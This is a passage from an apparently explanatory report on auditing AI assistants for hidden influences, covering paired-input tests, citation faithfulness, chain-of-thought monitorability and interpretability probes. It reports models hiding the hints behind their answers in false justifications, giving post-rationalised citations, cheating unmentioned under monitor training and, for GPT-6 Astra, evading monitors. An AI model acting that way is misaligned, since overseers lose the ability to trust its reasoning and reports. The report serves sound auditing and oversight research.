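In a bid, the proxies might be a national technical standard, a bank's name or an unusual turn of phrase. The office can check for remaining clues by giving the edited bids to another model and asking it to guess the original country. If its guesses beat chance, the edit missed some clues. The office can also run two versions of the test, one that changes only the country's name to measure the effect of the label, and one that changes every clue to measure their combined effect. Those clues include the company's name, however, and a well-known name carries its own reputation. Invented company names avoid that problem but make the bids somewhat less realistic.

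### Politically sensitive clients and insecure code

An irrelevant detail in a prompt can also lower the quality of a model's work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. In the system prompt, CrowdStrike told the model that it was writing code for a particular client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The client had no bearing on the coding tasks. CrowdStrike combined 50 tasks with 121 client descriptions and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second language model rated the security of the code.

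DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when no client was named and in 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or in relative terms what CrowdStrike calls an increase of almost 50%. Each client description accounts for 250 responses. If the baseline has the same number, a simple comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for 120 comparisons. Matching the responses by task might give a stronger result, but CrowdStrike does not name its statistical test or mention a correction. The better evidence for a real effect is that mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, two other subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, were also associated with significantly less secure code.

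CrowdStrike checked its judge model by having a person score 85 of the responses, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge was given the client's description. If it was, some of the difference might come from the judge's own associations with that description. An auditor who uses a model to rate answers should first remove the tested factor from the answers.

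Audits should also count refusals as an outcome. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, so an auditor who scores only the code it produces is comparing different sets of tasks. CrowdStrike ran the open weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or its filters, so the refusals must have come from the model. CrowdStrike thinks the insecure code is unlikely to be deliberate sabotage. It suggests that training for politically acceptable answers left the model with negative associations with these groups, which then affected unrelated work. A paired-input test cannot confirm that explanation because it varies only the model's input, not its training.

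### Removing and replacing documents

The same logic applies to retrieved documents. The auditor saves the set that the search returned and then removes one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this test:

CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

Here d is a document and c is a claim in the answer. If the assistant rejects a bid in 60% of runs with an old complaint in its input and in 35% of runs without it, the complaint scores 0.25. Removing the complaint also shortens the input and moves the other documents, so a careful auditor repeats the test with a neutral document of similar length in its place.

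Removing an input doesn't reliably show whether the model uses its information if the same information is available elsewhere. Suppose the complaint appears in both the supplier's file and a memo. Removing either copy leaves the other, so the recommendation hardly changes and both documents look unimportant. The auditor has to remove both together, and even that may not change the recommendation if the model also learned about the complaint in training.

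Replacing a fact gives a clearer answer because the passages then conflict with what the model learned in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false value and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from training. Abbas and colleagues ran 800 questions on each of six open-weight models. Among the answers they could classify, the share that came from training ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 13.3% for the largest Qwen model tested, which has about 15 billion parameters. They had to discard roughly a fifth of the cases because the answer contained neither value, and they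 cannot tell whether those cases differ from the rest.

The results also show that such tests are sensitive to unnatural edits. Qwen2.5-7B kept to its memorized answer in 4.6% of cases after a date shift of 2 to 5 years, 8.2% after a shift of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% after a shift of 120 to 200 years. A less plausible replacement makes a model look more dependent on its training than it would be with ordinary documents.

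An earlier version of the test changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage about the 2016 Olympics could have the year 2029 in its text and 2016 in its title. If a model took 2016 from the title, the test wrongly counted it as answering from memory. This error roughly doubled the measured rates.

In about a quarter of the cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value from the passage but also gave the value it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. The purchasing office should expect it from a current commercial model, which is far larger. If an auditor changes "four weeks late" to "on time" in a delivery record, she also has to remove the late penalty from the payment record so that the two records agree. She should read a sample of the edited files herself and search the answers for remarks about inconsistent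 documents.

### Context attribution

An input may contain hundreds of sentences, and testing them one at a time is slow. *Context attribution* estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a given answer. In the method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, the auditor takes an answer that the model has already written and follows these steps:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
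2. Delete a random selection of them, so that each source has a one-in-two chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would write the original answer from what is left.
4. Repeat the deletion and the calculation, at least 32 times in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments.
5. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the probability from the list of sources that stayed.

The linear model has the form

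logit P(answer) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v₁ is 1 if the first source stayed and 0 if it was deleted, and likewise for the others. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so that no sum of weights can predict an impossible probability. Each weight w is the attribution score of one source.

In an invented example, the assistant wrote that a supplier "poses a delivery risk", and its input contained an old complaint, a delivery record and a brochure. The fit gives b = −3 and weights of 4 for the complaint, 1 for the record and 0 for the brochure.

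| Sources left in the input | Logit | Probability of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, record and brochure | 2 | 88% |
| Complaint and brochure | 1 | 73% |
| Record and brochure | −2 | 12% |
| Brochure only | −3 | 5% |

The complaint is therefore mainly responsible for the statement. Deleting the brochure as well would not change any row.

Usually only a few sentences in the context matter for any one statement, so ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most small weights to exactly zero. It therefore needs fewer deletions than there are sources. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In tests on question answering and news summaries with two small models, ContextCite at 32 deletions matched or beat the alternatives. One alternative, adding up the model's *attention weights* (numbers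 that govern how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one), worked nearly as well on one of the models and poorly on the other. Because random deletion sometimes removes both copies of a duplicated fact, ContextCite can also detect duplicates that one-at-a-time removal would miss. But a linear model only adds effects together, so it poorly describes cases where two documents matter only in combination.

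Later methods reduce the cost. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up one-at-a-time removal, partly by running the deletions on a smaller stand-in model, though smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, went back to attention weights. A model has many *attention heads*, each with its own set of weights, and some heads are more useful for attribution than others. Their method, AT2, carries out deletions on a set of training examples and learns from them one coefficient θ for each head h:

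score of a source = sum over heads of θ_h × attention from head h to that source

Once AT2 has the coefficients, it can score the sources of a new answer without deleting any of them. Its developers report that it is about as reliable as methods that delete sources for every answer, and several times more efficient.

ContextCite needs the probability of an answer, and AT2 needs attention weights, which vendors seldom release. For a short answer such as "reject", the purchasing office can estimate the probability itself by running the model many times on each reduced input and counting how often it gives that answer.

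Cohen-Wang and colleagues hoped that ContextCite would also expose statements that a model made from its training, since no source would then receive a high score. Abbas and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and found that ContextCite distinguished answers based on memory from answers based on the passages no better than chance (AUROC 0.507). They attribute this to deletion removing support for an answer without forcing the model to choose between two values. The test included only 35 answers from memory, so it is modest evidence, and the result does not affect ContextCite's main purpose of ranking the sources within a context. But an auditor should not treat high or low scores as proof of whether an answer came from memory.

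### Correct citations and faithful citations

Many assistants cite the documents they retrieve, and a purchasing officer would naturally assume that a statement came from the document cited for it. A citation is *correct* if the cited passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the passage also influenced it. Suppose the model learned from news reports that a manufacturer delivers late. It lowers the manufacturer's score for that reason, but cites a memo in the office's files that mentions a late delivery. An officer who opens the memo will find the statement confirmed, although the memo did not affect the score. Researchers call this *post-rationalisation*.

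In the replacement experiment, models cited sources for claims from memory about as readily as for claims from the passages. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation. Abbas and colleagues then tried the usual automatic check, in which a second model estimates whether a passage supports a claim, but it could not distinguish the two kinds of claim. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well but fits their own test less well, because they had removed the remembered value from every passage. The cited passage therefore contradicted the claim, and the checker should have detected this. Its failure suggests that the checker was also weak.

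The best detector found compares the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the documents. Its average AUROC was 0.79, but at most 45% of its flags were correct, so flagging claims would have created more errors than it removed. The signal mostly reflects whether the model could already give a fact without the documents, but a model that can do so may still rely on them. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passage in 191 of the 220 claims where it could give the value without any documents.

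In a different test of citations, Khan and Bhuyan had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added the four words to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

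The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The test supports the claim that four matching words can redirect about one in seven citations on Wikipedia questions. Khan and Bhuyan draw the stronger conclusion that about one in seven is unfaithful, but the original citation of the Ledger article, for example, may well have been faithful. They acknowledge that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

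Khan and Bhuyan's use of a control is a useful model for other audits. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, and the new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. The unedited answers cited it in 100% of cases, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that were already cited. Without this control, the 79% to 90% result would be easy to mistake for overwhelming evidence of post-rationalisation.

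### When sources conflict

The tests so far show whether a source affects the answer. To support a claim about priorities, we also need to know which source the model follows when two disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats a common division of these conflicts into those between a document and the model's memory, between two documents, and within the memory itself. When the conflict is within its memory, the model gives different answers to the same question worded differently. All three kinds can affect the bid-ranking assistant. Its training may suggest that a supplier is unreliable while the office's records show punctual deliveries, two records may disagree, or the training text may have contained opposite reports about the company.

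Published studies seem to disagree about how often models answer from memory rather than from a supplied document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them. In a 2021 study that swapped names in a passage, models answered from memory 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used well-written false passages, models followed the passage 96% of the time. In a study that supplied 50 to 100 passages, models answered from memory in fewer than 3.6% of cases. *Three Regimes* attributes much of the disagreement to the quality and quantity of the evidence. This fits Abbas and colleagues' results, which depended strongly on the size of the edit. A rate measured in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how models will behave in an office with different documents.

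A model should sometimes answer from its own knowledge rather than follow the document. *Three Regimes* cites a study in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the input also contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

Facts that change over time need separate tests, because the training text will contain several answers. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments on such facts. It measures conflict within a model's memory by how much the model's answers vary in meaning, and persuasion by how far a contradictory document shifts them. How well known a fact was did not best predict persuasion, although designers had used it to decide when a model needs documents. This gives the office a reason to include supplier ownership, certification and delivery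 performance in its tests, even for well-known suppliers.

To test which of two conflicting documents the assistant follows, the auditor can write "delivered on time" in the official register and "delivered four weeks late" in a memo, then swap the two statements, then reverse the order of the documents. If the assistant follows the register in every version, it gives the register priority. If it always follows whichever document comes last, its answers depend on position, and the office cannot rely on it to follow the register.

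### Grok 4 and its owner's views

When a model chooses its own searches, the search log can show which sources it favors before anyone runs a test. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer on the same conflict referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

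The system prompt that Grok 4 showed users did not mention Musk. For controversial questions, it told the model to look for sources representing all parties. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok 4 did not look up Musk. It ran several general searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Willison guessed from this difference that when asked for its own opinion, the model reasoned from the fact that Musk owned its maker. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation.

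The log of what Grok 4 retrieved is good evidence that it sought out Musk's views, but much weaker evidence that those views determined its answers. To measure reliance, an auditor would have to repeat the question many times with Musk's posts in the input, without them, and with posts that took the opposite position. Single runs are particularly unreliable here. When another user asked for a one-word answer to the same question, Grok 4 searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

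The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues for research on models that covertly serve someone's interests. It cites a deployed model, apparently Grok 4, that consulted one individual's views. Grok 4 is an imperfect example because anyone who expanded the log could see its searches.

xAI responded by changing the system prompt. A comment in the version of 13 July acknowledged that drawing opinions from the developers' public statements was not the desired policy, and announced that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. Two days later xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Neither change altered the weights. A company that built its own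 product on the same model, with its own system prompt, would have had to run the paired questions again to find out whether the habit was still there.

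## Checking the model's own account of its reasoning

A paired-input test can show that a supplier's country lowers its score, but not how the model got from the country to the score. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the *chain of thought*, may reveal the steps in between. It is usually much longer than the paragraph of reasons that the bid-ranking assistant prints beside each score, and the officer may never see it. Its value as evidence depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reports what actually produced the answer.

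### Why the text can be evidence and why it can mislead

A standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Suppose it has to work out, for a tender, what each pump will cost to run for 15 years. It multiplies power by hours and by the price of electricity, then adds maintenance. If it cannot do all this in one pass through its layers, it has to write the intermediate figures in the text in some form.

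The way reasoning models are trained is a further reason to take their written reasoning seriously. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) contrasts these models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, with ordinary models that a user prompts to think aloud. Training pushes an ordinary model to make its reasoning look helpful and harmless, just like its other output. For a reasoning model, training mainly rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to that answer, so there is less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good.

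But the answer does not have to come from the text. If x is the input and c is the chain of thought, then

p(answer | x) = sum over c of p(c | x) × p(answer | x, c)

The input appears in both terms. A supplier's country can lower the score directly through the second term, regardless of the text. It can also lower the score through the first term, by making the model more likely to write about delivery risk. The score then follows from the text, but the text omits why the model brought up delivery risk. The model can subtract a few points for a country without writing out a calculation, so a chain of thought can easily leave this out.

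### The hint test

The usual test of faithfulness goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned it. Later researchers developed this into a procedure:

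1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a planted hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A).
3. Keep the runs in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Estimate how many answers would have moved there by chance, and subtract them.
5. Count the chains of thought that mention the hint, and divide by the number of runs left.

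In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. After it sees a hint, it switches from its original answer to the hinted option in 200 cases and to one of the two unhinted options in 60. Those 60 switches average 30 per option, so about 30 of the 200 switches to the hinted option are probably also due to chance, which leaves 170. If 51 chains of thought mention the hint, the mention rate is 51/170, or 30%. Without the correction, it would be 51/200, or 25.5%.

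This correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication on thirty models, points out that this assumption fails when the hinted option is correct, because a model that got a question wrong once may get it right on a second try. The replication therefore included a check in which the model answered each such question five times without the hint, and any question it got right at least once was dropped. This removed about 41% of these questions.

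The purchasing office can do this check without planting a hint. It can take the pairs of bids in which changing the country changed the decision and check whether the reasoning mentions the country. In the invented paired-input test, 40 decisions changed, against 12 in the control runs, so about 28 changes were due to the country. If 7 chains of thought mentioned it, the mention rate would be 7 out of about 28, or about 25%.

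### Results of hint tests

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint, including a user's own guess, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and what looked like leaked grading code. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of saying they had used the hints.

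Anthropic later stated in its system cards that such tests had stopped working because newer Claude models hardly followed hints. But in the thirty-model replication, every model still followed some incorrect hints, though the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed these hints more often than most models did and rarely mentioned them. A person designed the replication's experiments, and an automated system built at Redwood Research ran them. The designer thinks there is about an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

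All thirty models mentioned incorrect hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 when repeated questions were used to exclude lucky second tries. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may therefore be least likely to disclose an influence that agrees with its other evidence. For example, if a foreign supplier also has a late delivery on record, the assistant can cite the delivery without ever mentioning the country.

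A mention rate also depends on the judge, which in most of these studies is a second model that decides whether the reasoning mentions and uses the hint. Given the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, Claude 3 Opus found significantly less faithfulness than the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3 Opus's result was close to Chen and colleagues' figure, but R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than they had reported, and the replication could not explain why. The published rates are therefore poor benchmarks for other models or judges, and an auditor should label a sample of transcripts by hand before trusting a judge's count.

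Some vendors do not release the raw text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the reasoning, and that Google displays the reasoning in a console but does not return it through its programming interface. It also lists a setting in which Anthropic returns the raw text, but the newest Claude models returned only summaries in the thirty-model replication. The office should ask whether it is getting the raw text or a summary, because if a summary does not mention the country, either the model or the summariser may have left it out.

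*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. The office could ask in separate sessions whether bid A is stronger than bid B and whether B is stronger than A. If the assistant repeatedly answers yes to both, with persuasive reasons each time, it is fitting at least some of those reasons to the answer.

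### Truncating, corrupting and paraphrasing the reasoning

Other tests edit the chain of thought itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced three such tests, using Claude models.

| Edit | What the auditor does | Result that counts against the text |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once | The answer is the same as with the full text |
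| Corruption | Inserts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue | The answer ignores the mistake |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the reasoning and keeps its meaning | The answer changes, so it depended on something other than the stated meaning |

Suppose the assistant decides on 100 bids with full reasoning. If it reaches the same decision on 70 of them with no reasoning, the written reasoning changed at most 30 decisions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Lanham and colleagues found models could reach the correct answer even when their reasoning was stopped early or had errors inserted. A result for arithmetic is weak evidence about bids because, according to *Lie to Me*, a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning.

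The corruption test can miss a model's use of the text, because a model that notices the inserted mistake and corrects it will still give its original answer. All three edits test only whether the answer depends on the text. They would not detect a country penalty that works by steering the model's written reasoning towards delivery risk, because the low score does follow from what the model wrote.

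An auditor who can insert text into the model's reasoning can test whether a bidder's country affects the score directly or through the written reasoning. She takes the model's chain of thought for the domestic version of a bid, removes any mention of the country, and inserts it into a run on the foreign version. If the score is still low, the country affects it directly; if the score recovers, the country was acting through the text. This test requires open weights or the vendor's cooperation, and it can't be done with only summaries of the reasoning.

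### The dispute over unmentioned hints

Researchers disagree about what a low mention rate implies. *CoT Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 Oxford paper, takes the distrustful side. It estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 sampled recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% of the 42 papers on medical AI and 63% of the 27 on autonomous systems, though both groups are small. If a model can omit the hint that decided its answer, a doctor who reads its reasoning may be checking an argument that played no part in the diagnosis.

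METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, takes the opposing view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when a task requires it. The hints its researchers had copied from Anthropic's tests were so simple that a model could read off the answer without writing anything. The researchers therefore wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty, some requiring several steps of calculation, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so guessing was impractical.

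METR then counted a run as faithful if the text either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not use the clue without a chain of thought, METR found three in which the text plausibly did neither. The same models were unreliable under the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, even when the clue was complex. The two sides therefore disagree more about the standard than about the results. Showing the steps is enough for an auditor who wants to detect a calculation, but an auditor who wants to know where a fact came from needs the text to name its source.

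METR also had a second model guess from the text whether the first had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a clue. Detection stayed near 99% even for trivial clues, which seems to weaken the case for distrusting a model's stated reasoning. But these problems were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a sound derivation probably looked suspicious. A bid score that is three points too low does not stand out in that way. Even at the same accuracy, most flags would be wrong if hidden influences were rare. If 10 of 10,000 scores had a hidden influence, the detector would flag about 390 scores, about 380 of them wrongly.

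The experiment also used an unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues, which they often ignored without it. Dhoot, in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* (2026), tested eleven models without such a prompt. All of them followed simple hints without saying so, 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain. For hints that required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points, and when models followed such a hint, they worked it out in their written reasoning. Dhoot concedes that some models may have ignored the harder hints because they could not decode them.

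Whether a model needs its chain of thought depends on the model as well as the task. Dhoot measured this need as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with a chain of thought, minus its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Most of the models needed the chain of thought to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A finding that one model needs its chain of thought may therefore not hold for its successor. Dhoot also notes that a model could need the text and still write it in a form that nobody else can decode. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, a paper from October 2026, disputes in its title that a model's need for the text is enough to make monitoring work.

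*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that the hint test mistakes incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones. Any written account has to compress a very large calculation, and a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some of the models tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a fair criticism of the label "unfaithful", but an incomplete account is still of little use to the purchasing office if it omits the country, which is the one thing the office needs to know about.

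For a country penalty, those who distrust the model's stated reasoning have the better argument. If the reasoning mentions the country, the office has a strong lead, which it can confirm with a paired-input test, but it learns very little if the country isn't mentioned. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a compatible result from the MonitorBench benchmark, where influences that mainly affected the final answer were harder to detect in the text than those that shaped the intermediate reasoning. METR's argument is stronger for conduct that takes planning, such as covert sabotage.

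### Monitorability

OpenAI prefers to measure *monitorability*, which *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses long multiplication to explain how monitorability differs from faithfulness. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may skip that step, so its text is not fully faithful, but a monitor that also knows the fact can still follow the calculation. A text can also be faithful but hard to monitor if it contains everything relevant in a form the monitor cannot understand.

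OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations of three types:

- An *intervention* evaluation changes something in the input, such as adding a hint, and asks the monitor whether the change affected the answer.
- A *process* evaluation uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and asks which steps the model took.
- An *outcome-property* evaluation asks the monitor to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test.

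The score multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of the affected answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores zero, and one that flags answers by coin flip scores 0.25.

In December 2025, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and answers in almost every setting, and longer chains were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax. Monitorability was very low on one evaluation of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

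OpenAI also tried asking the model afterwards whether it had used the hint. This helped mainly when the monitor could read the model's chain of thought for that reply as well as the reply itself. The purchasing office could ask its assistant whether the supplier's country affected a score, but a simple "no" would be weak evidence that it didn't.

Guan and colleagues later corrected a selection error in their intervention evaluation. For each question, they had run the model 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and kept the questions where the change appeared to have an effect. Some of those effects were due to chance, which made monitorability appear to fall during one training run. The new method uses 60% of the runs to select questions and the remaining 40% to measure monitorability. If the office picks out the bids where country seemed to matter, it likewise needs separate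 runs to count how often the reasoning mentions country.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

During training, automated graders (usually other language models) score a model's work, and the scores determine what it learns. If a grader reads the chain of thought and penalises any mention of cheating, the model can improve its score by continuing to cheat without mentioning it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor had this result. Guan and colleagues therefore say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

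Developers can easily break the rule by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed in its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* that graders had seen some chains of thought during the training of models it later released. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that it had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. A buyer who plans to rely on chains of thought should ask the developer whether any grader saw them, because the buyer can't tell from the text.

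### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Keeping graders away from the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought took place. It attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, which often lack the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap between the models narrowed for long ones.

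It persisted even then in two evaluations, one of which resembles the purchasing office's problem. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained a rationale that appeared independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so an auditor should read the answer as well as the reasoning.

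Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the premise of METR's argument, because fewer tasks now require written reasoning.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI tests this with arbitrary instructions, such as to use only lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in only 1.7% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. As recently as March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most leading models complied less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better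 at evading monitors in some tests.

The cause of the change is still uncertain. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which runs each token through the same layers several times and so does more computation before it produces text. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its text. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

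A later test by AISI suggests that seeing the chain of thought can even make a monitor worse. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated security tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain the result. The monitor may have accepted the other model's justifications, or the two models may share blind spots because they are from the same family. For a time, OpenAI allowed AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective. Until someone explains the result, an auditor who uses a model as a monitor should run it once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate whatever either run flags. The auditor should also use a model from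 another developer where the vendor allows it.

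## Tracing an answer through the model's internal computation

A model can leave the supplier's country out of its written reasoning, but if the country affects the score, the effect has to pass through the model's activations. An auditor with white-box access can look for it there. Activations are unlabelled numbers, so she needs tools to find out what they represent and whether the model uses them.

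Most language models are *transformers*, in which each token has its own list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. A second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes the information at each token with thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the probabilities of the next token.

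### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that estimates from an activation whether some fact is true of the input. For an activation a, it computes

p(fact | a) = σ(w · a + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in a, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The auditor collects inputs for which she already knows the fact, records the activations at one layer, and fits w and b by logistic regression. The model itself does not change.

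In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a probe could detect harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly. They trained it on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, using 4,046 prompts. Some of these contained *jailbreaks*, texts added to get past a model's refusals. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on 3,850 test prompts from other datasets, including some with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

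A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a question mark was enough to identify many of them. Smith and colleagues removed such cues from the data. An auditor who probes for a supplier's country should likewise check that the foreign bids are not longer than the domestic ones.

The purchasing office could test whether a probe can identify the country from the model's activations on anonymised bids. If the probe succeeds on tenders outside its training set, the remaining details reveal the country and the activations preserve that information. As with the classifier of users' politics, the score may still not depend on the country, because a probe will use any pattern that predicts its labels, including patterns that the model's later layers don't use.

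### Activation patching and steering

To test whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to change an activation and see what happens to the output. *Activation patching* takes the replacement from a second real input:

1. Run the model on the domestic version of a bid and save its activations.
2. Run it on the foreign version and record the score.
3. Run the foreign version again, but at one layer and one token insert the activation saved in step 1.
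4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two scores the replacement removes.

effect = (patched score − foreign score) / (domestic score − foreign score)

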